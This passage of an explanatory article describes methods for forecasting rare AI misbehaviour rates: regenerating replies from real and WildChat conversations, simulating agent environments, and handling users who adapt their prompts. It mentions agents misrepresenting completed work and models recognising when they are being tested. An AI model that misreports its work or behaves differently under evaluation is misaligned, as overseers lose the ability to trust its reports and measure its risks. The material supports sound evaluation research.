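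To find the cause, the researchers regenerated GPT-5.4's replies to its own conversations. The rates should have been the same if the test setup matched the real one, but they differed for the categories with the largest errors. A test can therefore measure the wrong rate even with the right model and realistic prompts. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from what serves users, and they have since fixed this. Without that mismatch, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

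Building tests from real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The share for conversations with regenerated replies was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations.

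### What 100,000 conversations can detect

Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case at that rate. They point out that a sample of a million conversations is unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance is about 10%, yet a billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to cause problems and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, which is another form of importance sampling.

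People outside the company can't use its private conversations, but they can regenerate public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did this with about 100,000 WildChat conversations and five OpenAI models, then compared the results with real rates estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. Ninety-five percent of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a problem affecting 1 reply in 100 from one affecting 1 in 100,000, but usually not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the old one.

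WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used these models for short chats. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Newer public data would probably help, but no public collection can include requests that people make only after a new feature appears.

Agents are hard to test even with private data, because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of each action, using the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of similar actions and read-only access to network services. They tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions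 by OpenAI employees. When a third model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. This is encouraging, but a simulation that a model can't distinguish from a real session may still leave out the unusual circumstances in which an agent does something harmful.

### Users who adapt and models that change

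Both approaches rely on future prompts resembling past ones. Jones and colleagues tested only cases where the number of prompts grows and their distribution stays the same. In OpenAI's data, rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

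People who want harmful outputs will also change their prompts on purpose. In the numerical example, one prompt in 100,000 has a rate of at least 1.7%, so a single use of it is unlikely to cause harm. But if someone discovers that prompt and 10,000 people copy it, they will get about 170 bad outputs. The old average rate then no longer works in the arithmetic at the start of this section, because the queries aren't independent draws from the old distribution. Regenerating replies in old conversations also misses changes in user behavior, because those users were responding to a different model and can't react to what the new one writes. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure per-prompt rates after release and updating the forecast, which would catch a gradual shift but might be too slow for an attack that spreads within hours.

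The forecast also applies only to the version of the model the developer tested. Further training, a new system prompt or a different safety filter can change the rates, so the final test should use the complete system that users will get. Repeating the test throughout training is possible but takes a lot of compute, since regenerating 100,000 conversations at each of 100 checkpoints would take 10 million outputs. A developer could instead score known texts to follow the trend, and regenerate conversations only at a few checkpoints and for the release version.
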